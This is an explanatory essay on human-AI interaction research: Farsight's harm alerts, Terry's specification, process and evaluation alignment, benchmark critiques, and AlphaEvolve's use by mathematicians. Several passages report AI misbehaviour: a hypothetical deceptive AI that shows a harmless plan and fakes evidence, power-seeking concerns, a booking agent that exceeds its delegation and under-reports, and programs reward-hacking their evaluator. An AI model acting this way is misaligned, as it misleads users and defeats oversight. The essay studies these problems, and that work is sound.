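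That awareness does not always extend to harm. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered possible harms when writing prompts, but none of the six without it did. *Designing Responsible AI*, a 2023 paper that Terry co-wrote, drew on interviews with designers and responsible AI specialists who were already trying to address such concerns. It found that this work was changing designers' roles and creating new practices, goals and kinds of expertise, many of which researchers had not yet described. Google has tried to teach some of this to developers through *Learn to prototype Responsible AI with the PAIR Guidebook and MakerSuite*, a tutorial on AI story writing in which they use the Guidebook to decide what to ask and which design to choose.

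Farsight, which Wang, Terry and three others built, warns people about possible harms as they write prompts. When a teacher writes a prompt that gives feedback on students' essays, for example, Farsight compares it with more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures and shows a more prominent alert if many are similar. Clicking the alert opens a sidebar that lists related news stories and possible uses of the prompt, with a harm that might follow from each use. The teacher can then open a branching diagram that links the prompt to its uses, each use to the people it affects, and those people to possible harms. A language model suggests the entries, and the teacher can edit, delete or add to them.

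The alert is only a rough guide. It measures how closely a prompt resembles past incidents, so a dangerous idea with no precedent could look safe.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees in three groups of 14. Each participant first listed the possible harms of an email summarizer without help. They then examined a different feature using Farsight, a simpler version without a diagram, or a document combining existing guidance from Microsoft and academic research. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summarizer, again without help. On average, those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than at the start, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The group with the document showed almost no change.

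This is better evidence than a rating of the tool, because participants had to apply what they had learned to a new feature. But the harms they listed afterwards were rated no more likely or severe, on average, than the earlier ones. That result is uncertain, because the seven raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The last test came straight after the training, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

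Farsight helps people notice possible harms, but it did not help participants decide what to do about them. Some found this distressing, and one said it was "adding anxiety". The researchers later added links to safety advice when users export their list. A few participants thought of remedies unprompted, such as letting people appeal when a classifier removes their posts, and one said they would reconsider whether to continue with the feature.

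None of these studies followed a prototype through to release, so they cannot show whether prompting has led companies to ship more careless products, or whether Farsight would prevent it. Farsight is also voluntary, as a browser extension that people can add to AI Studio. One software engineer in the early interviews admitted to not using compliance tools "unless I have to". Wang and colleagues suggested that companies build such warnings into their prototyping tools, so that they also reach people who wouldn't look for them.

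## Interactive AI alignment: Terry's account of what users need from AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI to produce the outcomes people intend without harmful side effects. Much of the technical work happens before release, when developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In November 2023, Terry and four co-authors posted a paper about what happens after release, when a person tries to get something done with the system. The revised version, *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni et al., 2025), describes how the person and the AI have to settle what to produce, how to produce it, and whether the result is right. Terry and his colleagues call this interactive alignment. Their conceptual paper connects ideas from human-computer interaction and alignment research and applies them to existing products, but reports no experiment.

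### From two gulfs to three

In conventional software, the user chooses an operation such as deleting a word, the computer performs it, and the user looks at the result. The design theorist Donald Norman named two difficulties in this cycle, and HCI researchers have used his terms for decades. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out what input will achieve a goal, as when someone can't find the command for saving a file. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of understanding what state the system is in, as when someone has clicked "Save" but can't tell where the file went.

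With a language model, the user describes an outcome and the AI chooses the operations. Database queries worked this way before language models existed, but people can now describe what they want in ordinary language for almost any task.

Terry and colleagues argue that this change splits the gulf of execution in two. The specification gulf is the difficulty of telling the AI what you want and learning what it can do. The process gulf comes from the difference between how a person would do a job and how the AI does it. Many image generators, for instance, gradually turn random noise into a picture, which gives a painter few familiar ways to direct the work. The process gulf also affects evaluation, because seeing the steps can help people check the answer. Norman's gulf of evaluation becomes the validation gulf, the difficulty of verifying and understanding what the AI made, which may be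 hundreds of lines of code written in seconds.

### Agreeing on a to-do app

Each gulf has a matching kind of alignment. Terry and colleagues illustrate all three with a user who asks a coding assistant to write a to-do app.

Specification alignment means the user and the AI agree on what the AI should produce. The request leaves out the programming language, the device and the features. The assistant could reply that it will write an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items, and a user who also wants due dates can then say so. ConstitutionMaker, which turns criticism of a chatbot into written principles, serves the same purpose. Agreement on the goal doesn't guarantee good work, however, because an image model can include everything the user asked for and still draw it badly.

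Process alignment means agreeing on how the AI should do the job. An assistant building an app, for example, might show the user which code libraries and coding style it plans to use, so that the user can object. The user might also want to write some of the code to learn programming, in which case an assistant that wrote the whole app would defeat that purpose even if the app was what the user wanted.

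Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the result. The assistant could run the app in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage. It could add comments to the code, explain it in plain language or draw a diagram of its parts. A beginner needs more of this help than an experienced programmer.

Terry and colleagues recommend that users and the AI agree in advance when an action is expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo. They don't want people to have to approve every detail before the AI starts. When a mistake would do little harm, correcting a draft is often quicker. The timing of this agreement therefore matters more for an AI agent that spends money or sends messages than for one that drafts a to-do app.

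### An existing system that supports all three

The paper's most instructive case study is a spreadsheet system by Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues. The user types a request, and a language model writes code to process the data. The system hides the code and translates it into steps in plain language, which the user can edit and send back to produce new code.

Suppose a teacher asks for the average mark of the students who passed. The steps might be to keep every row with a mark of at least 50 and then calculate the average. If the pass mark is 60, the teacher can spot the mistake, change the number and run the request again. The teacher might never have noticed the mistake from the final average alone.

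The steps show how the system interpreted the request, let the user change the procedure, and help explain the result, so they support all three kinds of alignment. Terry and colleagues call them a surrogate process, meaning a simpler, controllable stand-in for what the AI did. The translation from code to steps follows fixed rules, so the same code always gives the same description, which is not guaranteed when a chatbot explains how it reached an answer.

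Participants in Liu's user study found the steps useful for understanding the code and finding errors. This is good evidence for the design but weaker evidence for the framework, because the study did not test whether thinking in terms of the three kinds of alignment helps designers build better products.

### What users have to learn about the AI

Sometimes the user has to adjust instead of the AI. If someone requests code in a programming language that the assistant never learned, the assistant should explain that it can't help. Terry and colleagues call this bidirectional alignment, a term they take from *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024). One direction, aligning AI to humans, means using people's goals and values to train, steer and customize AI. The other, aligning humans to AI, means helping people understand AI, criticize it, work with it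 and adapt to it. This includes spotting errors, auditing systems and deciding when not to use them.

Shen and colleagues based this account on a review of 411 papers, most published between 2019 and January 2024. They found much less research on evaluating AI with people involved than on automatic evaluation. They judged that researchers had done too little work on letting users customize AI interactively.

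Terry had a limited role in the review, as one of eight advisors among its 24 authors. Hua Shen, then at the University of Michigan, led the project. According to the statement of contributions, Terry supplied arguments about the state of alignment research, helped frame the project's aims and improved its definitions and data analysis. Morris had a larger role and worked on drafts of every section. The review quotes the definition of alignment from Terry's 2023 paper. The two works share authors and draw on each other, so their agreement is not independent support for either.

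The discussion has since grown well beyond this group. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, a workshop proposal from December 2025, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) report that a 2025 workshop at a machine learning conference drew more than 100 submissions. More than 100 people filled the room for a session that year at CHI, a leading HCI conference. The proposal lists "interactive alignment" as a topic for the next workshop, in Barcelona in April 2026, and cites two of Terry's papers, though he was not an organizer. The questions planned for discussion were still basic, including which values should guide alignment and how to measure it in both directions.

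Other researchers have applied the three kinds of alignment to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *DoubleAgents* (2025) uses all three to frame a system in which people refine an agent's rules for coordinating with others, the tone of its emails and when it should stop. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, keep the three and add two for repeated use: adaptation, which concerns what an agent should remember from earlier tasks, and recalibration, which concerns how people update their trust and expectations.

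Long and Chilton's example is an agent that books flights. A traveler accepts a less convenient airport because it saves $100. If the agent turns that choice into a permanent rule, it may pick the same airport on a day when time matters more. After several good bookings, the traveler may also stop reading the full itinerary. They count such a change as better alignment only if the traveler's trust matches what the agent can do. Their paper is a position paper, so its examples explain the additions but don't test them.

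### The safety problems outside the framework

Terry and colleagues consider only cases where a person uses an AI to achieve a specific goal. They largely set aside AI safety, malicious or deceptive AI, and specification gaming, in which an AI meets the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. They call these topics critical, but one could fairly object that they are setting aside the gravest alignment problems. In their review, Shen and colleagues describe the concern that advanced AI might seek power after release, in ways unnoticed during training, and that this could threaten human existence.

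A deceptive AI could exploit the three kinds of alignment by restating the request correctly, showing the user a harmless plan and then offering convincing evidence for a false result. If the user is a fraudster, even an honest AI could satisfy them completely while harming their victims. When the paper considers groups, it mainly discusses teams that share an AI and need to agree on a common goal.

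A well-trained model can still fail people who cannot steer or check it. Long and Chilton imagine an agent told to book a flight that finds the company's payment account has expired. It charges the traveler's personal card instead and reports only that the booking is complete. The flight is suitable and the agent did not mean to deceive anyone, but it made a decision the traveler had not delegated to it. Better training might make such cases rarer, but it cannot establish in advance what every user would authorize.

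This reply shows that interactive alignment is necessary, but it does not make the other dangers less serious. Terry and colleagues doubt that good design can fully close their three gulfs for very advanced AI. Such a system might have too many abilities to explain, work in ways nobody can interpret, and produce results beyond the user's expertise.

### Do alignment tests measure what users need?

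In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use Terry's three kinds of alignment to criticize how developers test AI. They write the behavior of a released system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as its instructions, memory, tools and interface, and C is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. Testing M alone cannot determine B, because S and C can also change it.

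For example, two medical services might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes the question straight to the model, while the other has the model collect the patient's medical history, current medicines and allergies before giving advice. The model's benchmark score is the same in both cases, but a patient could get very different answers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues made Terry's three kinds of alignment the first items in an eight-part scoring scheme. Two outside coders then applied the scheme to 16 benchmarks. No benchmark measured whether a model helped users check its answers, and only one, a test of agents that use tools, even partly covered users' control over the process.

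One objection is that anyone using a scheme drawn from HCI was bound to find HCI's concerns missing. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the scheme isn't neutral, but point out that several items correspond to established safety problems. Helping users check an answer, for instance, is related to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI whose work is hard for people to judge. Their answer is reasonable, though a count of missing measurements can't show how much harm the omission causes.

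They also tested whether instructions could get models to provide the missing help. Three models answered 15 questions about medicine, law and technology under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer. Coders who did not know which instructions a model had received rated how much it helped users check its answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages below are for the 12 questions that left out important details.

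| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The same instructions helped greatly with one model and not at all with another, so a company can't assume that a safeguard will still work after it changes models. But each average comes from only 12 transcripts, and newer models may respond differently. The coders judged only the text, and the study did not test whether real users caught more mistakes.

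### When users discover the goal as they go

In the to-do example, the user has a goal and needs the AI to understand it. In a 2026 study that did not involve Terry, Bäuerle and colleagues found that expert users may have to discover their goal.

They studied an interface for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves a computer program over many generations. The user provides a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, and the system uses the scores to guide further attempts. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

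Eleven mathematicians used the system on their own research problems for three months. They created more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers from the results. They usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. Many began with a brief description, looked at what the system produced from it, and revised the setup. One participant "deliberately didn't spend too long trying to think about what I wanted" because it was easier to correct the system's guess.

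Another participant was trying to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces generalized to any number of dimensions) as possible. The score didn't tell the system enough about whether it was getting closer. The participant considered giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them was a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, which would let the system explore while still favoring complete solutions. To write a useful score, they had to work out which incomplete solutions were worth pursuing.

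Bäuerle and colleagues call this intentmaking, which means discovering and refining a goal by working with the AI. It alternates with sensemaking, in which users interpret the results. Bäuerle and colleagues contrast intentmaking with "static specification alignment". That description is a little unfair to Terry and colleagues, whose framework allowed users to revise a request after seeing the output. But the framework mostly deals with correcting the AI's interpretation of a goal, whereas these mathematicians were also changing the goal itself.

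This has some support outside mathematics. *DoubleAgents* cites an earlier study in which people's standards for judging a model's output shifted as they read more of it. In 2023, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen described the move from choosing operations to describing outcomes, and Terry's paper built on that description. Nielsen went further in *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects* in June 2026, arguing that with advanced AI "the interface must help produce the intent itself".

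### Catching programs that cheat

The mathematicians also had to watch for reward hacking, a form of specification gaming in which a program raises its score without solving the problem. One program created a new type of list and redefined its length, which made the evaluation function score it incorrectly. Terry and colleagues had put specification gaming outside their scope, but the mathematicians routinely ran into it when trying to use an AI.

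The interface offers two checks that users can run on their setup before they commit to a long run. The first is a test stage, which runs the code and the evaluation function in a sandbox and shows the scores, often with a picture. If a mathematician wants to know how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, a picture of overlapping spheres would immediately show that the evaluation function wrongly allows overlaps. The second check is a critique agent, a language model that looks for weaknesses like those AlphaEvolve's developers had seen before.

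The critique agent caught common problems, but new forms of cheating still appeared during long runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users therefore ran short exploratory experiments, watched the results and restarted with better scoring.

Bäuerle and colleagues did not compare the interface with a version without these defenses, and they acknowledge that evidence for some of its AI aids is limited. Participants could also ask the developers for help and faced no strict limits on computing. Someone who had to pay for every run, or test each result in a laboratory, could not experiment as freely.

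### Checking a result and understanding it

Terry and colleagues divide evaluation alignment into verification (confirming that a result meets the user's goal) and comprehension (understanding the result). To show how hard verification can be, they cite a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and could not certify that it was correct.

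That example is now out of date, because computers can check every step of very large proofs. People still have to confirm that the computer checked the theorem they meant, which is a question of specification. A proof can also be correct without giving mathematicians any idea of why the theorem is true.

AlphaEvolve's users faced a similar gap. The evaluation function could score a program of more than 1,000 lines, but reading the code was a slow way to learn what it did. Users relied more on pictures and on the mathematical objects the programs built. AI-written summaries were vague but helped users decide which programs to examine more closely. One participant kept an experiment running after it found a solution, in case it found a simpler one. Others looked for the idea behind a successful program so they could apply it to another problem.

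How much people need to understand depends on what they will do with the result. Someone who only wants to use a to-do app can check that it adds and deletes items, but someone who has to repair it later needs to know how the code works.
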